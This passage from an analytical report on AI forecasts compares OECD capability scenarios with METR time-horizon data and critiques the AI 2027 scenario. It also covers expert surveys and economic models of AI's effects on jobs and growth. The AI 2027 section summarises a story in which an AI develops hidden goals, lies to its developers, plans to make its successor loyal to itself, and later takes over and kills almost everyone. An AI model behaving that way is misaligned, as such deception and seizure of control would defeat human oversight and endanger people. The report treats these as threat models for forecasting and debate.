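| Stalls | 7.2 hours | Never |
| Slows | 11.4 hours | October 2028 |
| Continues | 13.1 hours | November 2027 |
| Accelerates | 14.0 hours | August 2027 |
| Measured | About 40 hours | – |

The measured horizon is almost three times the value on the fastest curve. Starting that curve at GPT-5's release in August 2025 raises the value only to about 20 hours. The uneven scale that Fithian found doesn't explain the gap either, because the unusually easy stretch lies between 2 and 30 minutes and all of this growth happened well above that range.

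This doesn't mean that the Progress Accelerates scenario is coming true. The curves fell behind mainly because they started with the seven-month average doubling time since 2019 instead of the faster pace of 2024. Growth from 214 minutes in August 2025 to 40 hours in November 2026 implies a doubling about every four and a half months, and growth at that steady rate explains the data without further acceleration. The OECD's scenarios differ in how the doubling time changes later, but the larger error was in its starting value. With a steady doubling time of four months, the horizon would pass the one-month cap in August 2028, more than half a year before the Progress Accelerates curve does.

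METR's finding that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 also looks different from the OECD's rule. Under that rule, the doubling time shrinks a little at each step and doesn't halve until late 2028, whereas Anthropic's pace nearly doubled within a year. That pace may now hold steady or rise again, and a scenario with one sudden jump would probably have been as useful as one with a smooth curve.

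### What is left of the stall

The stall curve is wrong about software tasks at 50% success, but the Progress Stalls scenario also describes AI that is unreliable, learns little on the job, handles groups of people awkwardly and can do only simple physical work in controlled settings. The software horizon is evidence about problem solving and metacognition, but it provides almost no evidence about physical manipulation or social interaction.

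In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus argues that 50% is a low bar, that reliability is the main problem with this kind of AI, and that much of the recent improvement probably came from code interpreters, automatic checks and other tools around the models. Improvement of that kind could continue under Progress Stalls, which allows firms to keep building better products from existing models. But the scenario also describes AI that needs close support to complete short tasks, and agents able to finish a week's work, with or without such tools, would not fit that description.

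Reliability is a better defence. The stall plateau at 80% success is 52 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5 reached only 27, barely more than GPT-5. OpenAI's internal research tasks also support this defence, but cybersecurity tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) are evidence against it. In November 2025, AISI estimated that horizons on its tasks were doubling every eight months at both 50% and 80% reliability. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* later cut the estimated doubling time at 80% reliability by about half, and two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then beat even the faster trend. AISI could not tell whether they were an exception or the start of a new trend. Like METR's tasks, AISI's are easy to check, so the results may not carry over to ordinary office work.

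Simple AI Agents, which has strong software agents and weak creativity, is the closest match to the part of Progress Stalls that still holds up. The weak results in METR's November tests of judgement fit this description. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist quoted by Newsroom America, was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks. Mathematics doesn't fit at all. In Progress Stalls, AI in 2030 can do some university-level mathematics but struggles with new problems, whereas AI systems were already proving major theorems in 2026.

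Progress could also stall from a higher level. Hobbs and colleagues say AI might advance rapidly until 2027 and then plateau, and no measurement from 2026 can rule that out. Governments that use the four scenarios should therefore keep the stall scenario but move its starting point. Applying the same rules to a horizon of 40 hours at the end of November 2026, with a first doubling of four months, gives these 50% horizons for mid-2030.

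| Rule | Horizon in mid-2030 | In working time |
|---|---|---|
| Level off at double | 80 hours | Half a month |
| Each doubling takes 30% longer | 1,760 hours | 10 to 11 months |
| Steady doubling | 69,000 hours | 34 years |
| Each doubling takes 10% less time | Infinite from the end of March 2030 | – |

Even the updated figure for the stall scenario is above the original 57 hours for Progress Slows. The other three updated figures all exceed the OECD's one-month cap, so the published tables would show them as the same outcome. An updated paper would have to use the nine indicators to distinguish those three scenarios, and the indicators would first need rescoring because their current scores describe the AI of late 2024.

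## One detailed story as a best guess: AI 2027

The OECD's curves show how fast AI might improve, but not who would own the best systems, who would try to steal them or how governments would react. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) answered those questions in *AI 2027*, a single story with dated events. They called it their best guess and said their goal was predictive accuracy. In the story, AI takes over AI research during 2027 and surpasses people at every cognitive task by about the end of that year. By 2030, AI has either killed almost everyone or given a small committee power over the world. According to Rodriguez and Cox (2026), millions of people have read *AI 2027*, including the US vice president.

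The lead writer, Daniel Kokotajlo, left OpenAI in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI.

### The case for a single story

Eli Lifland, another of the writers, explained why they wrote a detailed story in AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview. Many people said that some kind of AI takeover was possible, but hardly anyone had worked out how one would unfold from beginning to end. A concrete story also gives critics something specific to dispute. If Chinese spies steal the leading model in February 2027, a security expert can explain what would stop them, whereas the claim that AI companies "may face security challenges" is too vague to dispute. Lifland also expected a story to reach more people than an abstract argument and to make the problem feel more real.

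Forecasters who publish a set of scenarios can avoid committing to a prediction, because one of the scenarios will probably resemble whatever happens. The best argument for writing a single story is that they have to commit to one. But each added detail makes the whole story less likely to come true. Lifland said the team wanted AI 2027 to be as plausible as possible for its level of detail.

A story can be a best guess overall without including the most likely event at every step. In Lifland's example, there is a 3% chance each month that something extraordinary happens. A writer who always chose the most likely outcome would produce a five-year story in which nothing extraordinary happens, although the chance of five such years is only 0.97^60, or 16%. Lifland thinks *AI 2027* should probably have included more surprises.

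### How the team wrote it

Lifland wrote most of the first draft in early 2024. Thomas Larsen joined later that year, Romeo Dean worked on computing and security, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it more engaging. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the scenario one period at a time, starting from the present and asking what would happen next until they reached an ending. They then scrapped the draft and started again, many times.

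More than 100 people commented on drafts, and about 25 war games informed the story. AI Futures Project's *About Us* describes the game, which takes 8 to 14 players four hours. It begins at the story's April 2027, just after an American company has built an AI that outperforms the best human programmers. Most games end with superintelligence, and a few end in a world war. The games could help the writers imagine how governments might react, but they couldn't test whether such an AI would exist by April 2027, because every game starts with one.

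The team also published research supplements on compute, timelines, the speed of progress after coding is automated, AI goals and security. It wrote most of the compute forecast early and used the numbers directly in the story. It wrote the timelines forecast later, when moving the events to 2028 or 2029 would have meant a lot of rewriting. Lifland said this forecast mainly explained the team's reasoning, so readers shouldn't treat 2027 as the output of a model.

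The writers first wrote the ending in which the race continues, which they consider more likely. They added a second ending to show what success might look like and to avoid seeming too sure of disaster. They also tried to write a version with a much longer slowdown, but couldn't make the international politics believable. In the published slowdown ending, a few months are enough to make AI safe, and Lifland acknowledges that this takes luck.

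### From coding agents to 2030

The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company focused on AI that can speed up AI research. Its progress multiplier is how many times faster it finds better methods than it would with human researchers alone.

| Date in the story | OpenBrain's best AI | Progress multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 solves well-specified coding problems but is bad at long tasks | 1.5 |
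| January 2027 | Agent-2 nearly matches top experts at designing and running experiments | 3 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 outperforms the best human programmers | 4 |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 outperforms every human AI researcher | 50 |
| About the end of 2027 | Superintelligence | 2,000 |

In March 2027, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which together do the work of 50,000 of the best programmers at 30 times human speed. This makes algorithmic progress only four times as fast, because experiments need compute and each extra programmer adds less. Overall AI progress roughly doubles in speed, since AI 2027 attributes about half of it to increases in compute.

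The much bigger jump, from 4 to 50, depends on research taste, the ability to choose which experiments are worth running. OpenBrain trains Agent-3 on open research problems until it acquires this skill. By September, 300,000 copies of Agent-4 make a year's worth of progress in methods every week.

Meanwhile, China steals Agent-2 and stays only a few months behind. Agent-4's training has rewarded success much more than honesty, and the model has developed goals of its own. It plans to make its successor loyal to itself instead of to OpenBrain. Researchers discover that it has lied about work that could expose it, and a whistleblower leaks the evidence. A committee of company leaders and government officials has to decide whether to slow down, according to the AI Futures Project's summary.

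If the committee keeps racing, the government deploys OpenBrain's AI throughout the military and the civil service. Robots build more robots from 2028. The United States and China agree to replace their rival systems with one that serves both countries, but both countries' AIs are secretly hostile, and the new system serves those AIs instead. In 2030, once it can survive without people, it kills almost everyone with a biological weapon.

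If the committee slows down, OpenBrain brings in outside researchers and returns to a design whose written reasoning people can check. It then builds a superintelligence that obeys the committee. China's AI is hostile but weaker, and it accepts a deal that gives it resources in space. Even in this hopeful ending, a few people control everyone else's future, though they happen to use their power in a way that is largely good for the world.

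### The most likely year is not the median

The mode is the single most likely year for advanced AI to arrive, and the median is the date by which it has a 50% chance of having arrived. The two can be years apart because advanced AI can't arrive before the date of the forecast but could arrive decades after it.

Here is an invented forecast from early 2025 with that shape.

| Year of arrival | Probability | Probability by the end of the period |
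|---|---|---|
| 2025–2026 | 5% | 5% |
| 2027 | 16% | 21% |
| 2028 | 14% | 35% |
| 2029 | 11% | 46% |
| 2030 | 9% | 55% |
| 2031–2035 | 24% | 79% |
| 2036–2045 | 11% | 90% |
| Later or never | 10% | 100% |

AI is most likely to arrive in 2027, but that year has only a 16% chance, and the median is in 2030. Someone who reads about the most likely year first and the median later may think the forecast has slipped by three years, even though it hasn't changed.

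This is roughly what happened to *AI 2027*. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), the AI Futures Project objects that the Guardian and other newspapers compared its old most likely year with newer medians, and that some of them implied it had been confident about 2027. The writers share some of the blame, because they put the year in the title and readers had to look in the project's *Footnotes* to learn that the writers' medians were later. They added a clear note to the front page only in November 2025.

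In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander described the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that about four in five possible futures would be slower. The invented forecast gives almost the same figure for 2027. He also admitted the team kept the date partly because changing it would have been annoying.

These are two of the writers' median forecasts for artificial general intelligence, which they define as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

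| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024, as drafting began | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025, at publication | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

The newspapers were therefore right that the forecasts had moved later, but they exaggerated by how much. The forecasts have since moved earlier. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is AI so good that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The medians moved slightly earlier again in the next update, in which Brendan Halstead gave a 60% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035, assuming nobody deliberately slows AI down.

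Rodriguez and Cox report that Kokotajlo's median forecast for the full automation of AI research, as of late July 2026, was the end of 2028. That is about 15 months after Agent-4 appears in the story.

### The forerunner and the follow-up

In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Kokotajlo published an earlier scenario, a blog post called *What 2026 Looks Like* that described the next five years of AI. He correctly predicted that models would reason step by step in writing, that developers would use more compute to run models as well as to train them, that training runs would cost $100 million, and that the United States would restrict exports of AI chips.

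Alexander lists three misses. Two events came earlier than the post predicted: the chip controls in late 2022 instead of mid-2024, and AI beating people at the board game Diplomacy in 2022 instead of 2025. The third miss was a wave of AI propaganda that failed to appear. The post is good evidence that a detailed story can get important things right, but it is only one case, and people remember it because it succeeded. The post also stopped before the part that *AI 2027* is most famous for, since Kokotajlo left 2027 and later years for a sequel.

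The AI Futures Project published its next big story, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in July 2026 as "a recommendation, not a prediction". In it, the United States and China agree to prevent a runaway acceleration of AI research, which delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. AI companies must publish their research methods, and other companies and countries catch up with the leaders. Development pauses in the mid-2030s at the level of top human experts while researchers work on safety. Even so, only 8% of Americans still have jobs by 2036–37, and a dividend from the AI economy supports everyone.

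The writers give Plan A or something like it a 5–20% chance of happening. Such low odds would be a serious weakness in a best guess, but they matter less for a proposal, which can be good advice even if nobody follows it. Plan A should be judged on whether it would work and whether the alternatives are worse. Kokotajlo thinks it would still carry about a 15% risk of total catastrophe.

A deal that collapsed could be more dangerous than no deal, because both countries would resume the race with perhaps 10 or 100 times as much compute as when they stopped. Plan A therefore calls for destroying the data centres built after the agreement if it breaks down. A fair objection to the plan, regardless of how likely it is to be adopted, is that two hostile governments might not do this.

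Some of Plan A's claims can also be checked directly. It assumes that about 99% of AI-relevant compute is in large data centres that governments could declare and inspect. If much more of it were hidden, verification would be far harder. Plan A also forecasts that superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without the deal.

### titotal's critique of the timelines model

The most thorough criticism of *AI 2027* concerns its supplement on dates, AI Futures Project's *Timelines Forecast*. The supplement estimates when a company will have a superhuman coder, meaning AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply. One method extends the trend in METR's time horizons. The other starts with the date when AI will master RE-Bench, a set of research engineering problems, and adds the time needed to close several remaining gaps between that and a superhuman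 coder.

In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), the forum writer titotal, a computational physicist, examined the code behind AI 2027's timelines. The original model gave about 40% probability to a curve in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the same rule the OECD later used for Progress Accelerates. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the curve reaches infinity after 45 months, whatever the starting horizon.

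The forecast therefore hardly depends on the starting horizon, which makes it hard to defend as an extrapolation from the capabilities of today's AI. If a superhuman coder needs a horizon of ten working years, as Lifland estimated, the curve gets there in 37 months from a starting horizon of 15 minutes. Starting from 15 nanoseconds, which is 60 billion times shorter, it takes 45 months.

titotal found other problems:

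- The model implied that AI research was already about two-thirds faster than in 2022, while one of its forecasters put the gain from AI tools at 3–30%.
- The supplement showed a curve fitted to RE-Bench scores, but the simulation used dates that the forecasters had chosen themselves.
- A graph that the team shared as the prediction of *AI 2027* didn't come from the model.

titotal also drew six curves that arguably fit METR's data. They put the superhuman coder anywhere from less than a year away to ten years away, or never.

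Lifland and Kokotajlo thanked titotal, paid a $500 reward and agreed to correct several mistakes. They kept their main conclusion that a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 was a serious possibility. Lifland's revised models still put the probability at 25–40%. They argued that nobody can forecast advanced AI from data alone, so forecasters have to estimate some factors by judgement. They also considered their model the best available and challenged critics to build a better one.

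*Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* argues that titotal sometimes demands too close a match with past data. *Comments on AI 2027* includes a different criticism, that forecasting by adding up the remaining gaps has a poor record because people tend to discover new gaps once AI has closed the old ones. The reply is that earlier benchmarks were more obviously far from general ability than RE-Bench is.

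titotal was right about the model. It turned the forecasters' judgement into precise-looking dates and added little evidence of its own. Corrections to it helped move Lifland's median for general intelligence from 2031 to 2033 in July 2025. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which replaced it that December, put full coding automation three to five years later, largely because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before that point. But a bad model doesn't show that its date is wrong. By mid-2026 the team estimated that real progress was 70–90% as fast as in the story, which is much closer than the quality of the model would suggest.

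### Weak steps in a vivid story

titotal's broader complaint was that an engaging story and a set of technical supplements made each other look more reliable than they were. A reader who is absorbed in a story doesn't stop to ask how likely each event is, and a smooth narrative can make a guess feel as solid as a measured trend.

*AI 2027* is open to this criticism. AI Futures Project says the story stops being anywhere near a robust prediction after April 2027. The text links to an appendix on why uncertainty grows so much after 2026, but the monthly entries remain just as specific, and the one for July 2027 even gives OpenBrain's approval rating. The AI's goals are another weak step. Lifland recalled giving this set of goals a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%, yet everyone's fate in the race ending depends on them.

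AI 2027 defends its detail by arguing that vague forecasts have the same weak steps but make them harder to see. For example, a claim that AI might escape human control also assumes something about the AI's goals, without saying what. This is a good reply to other people who warn about AI, but it is less convincing to someone who thinks the evidence doesn't support any particular story.

Readers can judge the story better by asking which steps its outcome depends on. The biological weapon is the most memorable detail of the race ending, but it matters little. Lifland thinks that once hostile AI runs everything, people have already lost, however it gets rid of them. The theft of Agent-2 matters much more. Without it, China would be further behind, and the committee would have more time and less reason to keep racing. The jump in the progress multiplier from 4 to 50 matters most. If research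 taste is hard to train, or if experiments can't run fast enough, OpenBrain could have superhuman programmers in 2027 and still be years away from superintelligence.

The team pays $2,500 for good alternative scenarios, and one early adviser, David Abecassis, has written a different branch of the story. A government could also keep most of *AI 2027*, change one of these steps and work out which later events would still happen.

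## Attaching probabilities and economic models to scenarios

Planners can quantify several scenarios by asking a large panel how likely each one is, or by assuming that a scenario occurs and calculating its effects on output, wages and jobs. Researchers have now done both for 2030, but the two sets of results are hard to combine.

### Experts divide their forecasts among three futures

The Forecasting Research Institute began its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the first three surveys. The 339 experts include highly cited AI scientists, economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy specialists. Members of the public and superforecasters answer the same questions. Most of the superforecasters finished in the top 2% for accuracy in one year of a large American forecasting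 tournament.

One question is about which of three scenarios will best match the state of AI at the end of 2030. The institute's announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, summarises the two outer scenarios.

- **Slow progress:** AI is a useful assistant but falls short of transforming society.
- **Moderate progress:** AI ends up somewhere between the other two scenarios.
- **Rapid progress:** AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, outcompetes any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer by itself.

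Each person split 100% probability among the three scenarios. On average, the experts gave 28% to slow progress and 23% to rapid progress, which leaves 49% for moderate progress.

| Share given to rapid progress | Average | Median | Middle half of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 23% | 20% | 10–30% |
| Public | 26% | 23% | 12–35% |

A quarter of the experts gave the rapid-progress scenario a probability of 10% or less, and another quarter gave it 30% or more. One called the rapid scenario "unhinged". Profession explains little of this disagreement. Across the survey's questions about progress, only 32 of 408 comparisons between types of expert showed a significant difference, roughly what chance would produce. Superforecasters mostly agreed with the experts, and where they differed, they usually expected less progress.

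The public's answer is odd because the public expected less from AI than the experts did on most other questions. For example, the median member of the public thought AI would assist with 10% of American work hours in 2030, while the median expert said 18%. One possible explanation is that people with no strong view split their answer evenly, which would give each scenario 33%.

### A share of votes is not a probability

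Murphy and colleagues first reported the experts' 23% as the chance of rapid progress. A reader commenting on *Introducing LEAP* objected that this misreported the result, because the experts were asked what percentage of panelists would choose each scenario in 2030. The institute later changed its wording to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario, and Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes this version.

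The difference can be large. Suppose a forecaster gives rapid progress a probability p. If it happens, a share s₁ of the panel will recognise it as rapid. If it doesn't, a share s₀ will choose "rapid" anyway. The forecaster should then expect this share of votes for rapid progress:

expected share = p × s₁ + (1 − p) × s₀

These invented cases all give 23%.

| Panel choosing "rapid" if progress is rapid | Panel choosing "rapid" if it isn't | Implied probability of rapid progress |
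|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 80% | 10% | 19% |
| 80% | 20% | 5% |

Since experts already disagree about how impressive today's AI is, some will probably disagree in 2030 too. The survey can't show how much of the 23% comes from expecting rapid progress and how much from expecting a divided panel.

A later question avoids the problem by setting a threshold. The survey in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), run in April and May 2026, asked whether more than half the panel would agree, before 2100, that artificial general intelligence exists. Because the answer will be yes or no, a percentage is a real probability. The definition of artificial general intelligence is also stricter. AI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation,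 and cost at most five times as much as the person. The median expert gave an 80% chance that the panel would reach the threshold before 2100 and, if it did, a median date of 2050.

The same survey found that experts and superforecasters had raised their estimates of AI's impact by 2040 since the previous summer, the superforecasters by about twice as much. The experts still expected much slower progress than METR's trend implies. Their median date for an 80% time horizon of eight hours was 2030, and the superforecasters' was 2028. METR measured a horizon of just over three hours while the survey was still open. Reaching eight hours from there takes 1.4 doublings, or between five and ten months at doubling times of four to seven months. The median expert therefore either expected a sharp slowdown or gave the trend little weight.

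Other forecasters have started with scenarios and assigned probabilities to details in them. Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) wrote four scenarios set in 2030 and asked a workshop of about 20 people to forecast related events. Only five or six people answered each question on average, so the organisers warn against treating the results as authoritative.

### Conditional forecasts

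A conditional forecast estimates one thing assuming that another has happened. "Unemployment will reach 8% by 2030" is unconditional, while "if AI can do most office work by 2029, unemployment will reach 8% by 2030" is conditional. Forecasters can score the second forecast only if the condition comes true.

Sarma and colleagues recommend conditional questions because officials need to know what their decisions would change. A minister who is told that an event has a 20% chance of happening learns little about whether a new policy would raise or lower that chance.

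Conditional forecasts also show where people disagree. If a forecaster gives the three scenarios probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, and expects economic growth of g₁, g₂ and g₃ in them, the overall growth forecast is

g = p₁g₁ + p₂g₂ + p₃g₃

Three invented forecasters all expect growth of 2% a year if AI progress is slow and 3% if it is moderate.

| Forecaster | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | Growth if rapid | Overall forecast |
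|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 30% | 50% | 20% | 5% | 3.1% |
| Ben | 30% | 50% | 20% | 15% | 5.1% |
| Cal | 30% | 30% | 40% | 5% | 3.5% |

Ben agrees with Ana about AI but not about economics. Cal assigns rapid progress twice the probability that Ana does, but Cal's overall forecast is much closer to hers than Ben's is.

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) found in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* that experts disagreed about the economy mainly because they held different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to it, and less because they held different beliefs about the pace of AI progress. A better forecast of AI capability would therefore leave much of the economic disagreement unresolved, which makes a model of how capability affects the economy especially useful.

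### From automated work to growth and wages

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, September 2026), from the Anthropic Institute, contains the fullest model of this kind for 2030. The institute is part of Anthropic, which makes Claude and has an obvious interest in how governments picture AI's economic effects, although the paper states that its views are the authors' own. The paper presents three scenarios for the United States, which differ in these assumptions about 2030.

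| Assumption | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all labour tasks that AI can affect (m) | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work done with AI (d) | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain where people or firms use AI | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that automates the work (ψ) | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks for each task automated (ρ) | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |

**How much work AI does.** Multiplying the first two rows gives the share of tasks AI performs, which is 4%, 12% or 30% depending on the scenario, compared with 1.4% at the starting point in mid-2026. All of this work is in cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs), which employ 62% of American workers. In the extreme scenario, AI therefore does almost half of today's cognitive work.

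**How much productivity rises.** If a is the natural logarithm of the productivity gain on each task, the rise in total factor productivity, meaning output from a given amount of labour and capital, is approximately

0.6 × m × d × a

The 0.6 is the share of national income that goes to workers. In the substantial scenario, a is 0.45, so productivity rises by 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45, or about 3%. In the extreme scenario, it rises by about 13%. GDP rises by much more than productivity because AI makes capital more profitable and investors build more of it.

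**Who receives the income.** When AI only helps a worker, the task stays with the worker. When AI takes over the task, the payment for it moves to the owners of capital. New human tasks offset part of the loss, so the share of tasks that workers lose on balance is

(1 − ρ) × ψ × m × d

This is 1% in the modest scenario, about 7% in the substantial one and 27% in the extreme one. Labour's share of income falls by almost the same proportions, because the other effects roughly cancel out. In the extreme scenario it falls by a quarter, from 60% to 45%.

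In the model, firms need fewer cognitive workers and more of everyone else. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, an interactive version of the model, gives the example of construction, where faster designs and permits could mean more projects and more work for builders. But an office worker can't become an electrician at once. Unemployed people in the model look for jobs in both groups of occupations, and their search is much less effective outside their own group. Wages for cognitive work also adjust slowly, so firms lay people off instead of cutting pay enough to keep them.

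In the model, AI increases research by making the economy richer, because the economy spends a fixed share of GDP on research in any given year. New ideas take decades to have their full effect, and they raise the stock of ideas by only 0.6% by 2030, even in the extreme scenario.

| Result at the start of 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP compared with no AI | – | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
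| Annual GDP growth | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour share of income | 60% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Cognitive wages compared with no AI | – | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other wages compared with no AI | – | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Cognitive employment since mid-2026 | – | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

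The modest results are close to the estimates of economists who expect little from AI. The substantial results resemble forecasts that banks and consultancies published in 2023. Korinek and colleagues compare the extreme scenario with stories such as *AI 2027*. Growth of 15% a year would be more than three times the 4.7% the United States reached in 1999, the best year of the dot-com boom.

### What the boom depends on

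In the extreme scenario, the capital stock is 56% larger than it would be without AI. Korinek and colleagues assume that capital is normally worth about three and a half years of GDP, so the extra 56% is about two years of GDP. Investors would have to build all of it between mid-2026 and the start of 2030, on top of ordinary investment. They acknowledge that their assumption is higher than five years of saving at past rates would imply, but argue that much of the new capital would be compute, which investors around the world finance and companies can build in a year or two. That is a reasonable argument for a fast response, but two years of GDP is still an enormous amount.

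The supply of capital also determines whether workers gain. These are the extreme scenario's results for different values of the supply elasticity, the percentage by which the capital stock grows for each 1% rise in the rent it earns.

| Supply elasticity | GDP compared with no AI | Average wage compared with no AI | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +21.3% | −9.2% | 41.2% |
| 3 (the paper's choice) | +32.4% | +9.7% | 45.2% |
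| Unlimited | +43.3% | +30.1% | 49.1% |

When capital is scarce, its owners can charge more for it and less remains for wages. The same AI can therefore make the average worker richer or poorer, depending on how quickly firms can add chips, power and buildings.

Total labour income in the extreme scenario is almost the same as it would have been without AI, since 45% of an economy 32% larger is about 60% of the original one. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie*, takes this as support for the argument that labour income doesn't have to fall when labour's share does. But cognitive workers as a group earn 31% less than they would have without AI, and other workers gain nearly as much as cognitive workers lose. A payment to cognitive workers of about 9% of GDP, roughly the cost of Social Security and Medicare combined, would cover their loss and still leave everyone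 else better off.

Tabarrok's point holds only if AI makes the economy much larger. Korinek and colleagues also combined the substantial scenario's capability and adoption with the extreme scenario's job disruption and a capital elasticity of 1. GDP was 7.2% higher than without AI, but labour income fell, and protecting cognitive workers would have taken 84% of the gain. This combination is probably more worrying for a finance ministry than the extreme scenario, because many people would need compensation and there would be little new income to fund it.

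### What Americans expect

Korinek and colleagues also wanted to know which scenario the public's expectations resemble. The polling company Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 American adults in August 2026. It asked when AI would match a skilled professional at eight tasks, from writing routine emails to making a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize. It also asked how widely people would use AI at work, how much time AI would save, whether it would work alone, and how long a displaced worker would need to find a job in a new occupation.

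The median respondent expected AI to manage six of the eight tasks by 2030 and people to use it for 40% of what it could do. Opinions varied widely. While 39% expected AI to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, 40% said it never would. About 30% thought AI saved no time even on tasks that suited it, while 49% thought it would at least halve the time.

The survey didn't ask about GDP or unemployment, so Korinek and colleagues estimated them by feeding the answers of each of the 3,259 people who answered all five questions into the model. The median result was GDP 8.6% higher than without AI and unemployment of 4.6%, very close to the substantial scenario. According to Anthropic, about 10% of respondents gave answers in line with the extreme scenario.

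This match depends heavily on how the researchers converted eight tasks into a share of the economy. They counted six of the eight tasks as 71% of cognitive work, which makes m equal to 0.44. But cognitive workers in the survey gave a median estimate of 27% for the share of their own working time that AI could handle by 2030. That figure would make m about 0.17, below even the modest scenario. People may underestimate the threat to their own jobs, or they may know their own jobs better than the list of tasks. Either way, the survey is weak evidence that the public expects the substantial scenario.

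### What a conditional model cannot settle

Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to their scenarios. Their model can show what 15% growth would require, but it can't show whether AI will become capable enough, because capability is one of the inputs. Anthropic says the extreme scenario would probably require AI that improves itself, but the researchers assume a larger gain on each task instead of modeling self-improvement. More than one economist who reviewed the work thought it might underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress.

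The LEAP panel's probabilities are a poor match for the model's scenarios, because LEAP's scenarios describe what AI can do at the end of 2030, while the model's also cover how many firms use it and stop at the start of that year. Using them to fill the gap anyway, with 28% for the modest scenario, 49% for the substantial one and 23% for the extreme one, gives an average GDP gain of 12%, over 60% of which comes from the extreme scenario. If the real chance of the extreme scenario is 5%, one of the values consistent with the panel's answers, and the other 18 points go to the substantial scenario, the average falls to 7.6%. The result therefore depends mostly on the probability of the extreme scenario, which is the least familiar of the three.

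Real outcomes are also likely to mix the scenarios. By 2030, AI might outcompete every software engineer without having found a cure for cancer, and LEAP's panelists would have to decide which scenario that resembles most. The economic model handles mixtures better, because anyone can change its inputs separately in Anthropic's online version. But the model always multiplies capability by adoption. All else equal, AI that could affect half of all tasks and was used for a fifth of that work would have the same effect as AI that could affect a fifth of tasks and was used for half of that work, even though a government would need different policies for the two.

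Definitions also matter here. Korinek and colleagues argue that researchers can potentially measure every input, so new data will show which scenario is unfolding, but their own starting point suggests this won't be easy. They put AI's share of tasks at 1.4% in mid-2026, partly on the basis of how people use Claude, while Murphy and colleagues cite an estimate that generative AI was already assisting with 4.1% of American work hours in November 2024. The two figures measure different things, so which scenario the data appear to match could depend on which measure is used to set the threshold.

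### Parameters from ordinary times

Many of the model's other numbers come from a period when AI had little effect on the labour market. From 2010 to 2019, about one in seven unemployed Americans who found work moved between cognitive and other occupations. The modest scenario uses the search difficulty this rate implies. The other two scenarios assume that changing occupation becomes two or four times as hard. That is plausible if many people are looking for work at once, but nobody has observed AI displacing enough workers to measure the effect.

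The speed at which wages adjust matters even more for unemployment. If cognitive workers' wages could fall freely in the extreme scenario, they would end up 42% lower than without AI, but only 2.6% of these workers would be unemployed. If wages hardly moved, 24% would be unemployed. Korinek and colleagues chose a speed in between and say that economists don't agree on the right value. The 17.9% unemployment rate in their main results is therefore much less certain than it looks.

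All three scenarios also assume that different kinds of work complement one another, so that cheaper AI work increases the demand for human work. Published estimates differ on whether this is true across the economy. If AI work tended to replace human work, labour's share of income would fall further. The model also leaves out advances in robotics, so the large wage gains for builders and electricians depend on machines remaining unable to do those jobs.

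The Anthropic Institute's model deliberately leaves out the fall in consumer spending that holds back growth in Britain's Transformation Economy scenario. This is perhaps its most important omission, because it means the model can't help officials decide whether mass automation would bring a boom or stagnation. The model also leaves out ordinary recessions, although a recession unrelated to AI could easily raise unemployment before 2030.

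The three scenarios diverge almost entirely after 2027. Korinek expects it to become clear in the next year or two how fast AI's capabilities, use and productivity gains are growing, according to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026), though other economic shocks could obscure the early signs. In the 2010s, 19% of unemployed cognitive workers who found work did so in other occupations. A sharp fall in that share while layoffs were rising would be a sign that the model's pessimistic assumptions about job search were closer to the truth, whatever was happening to GDP.

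## Does a plausible scenario need a probability?

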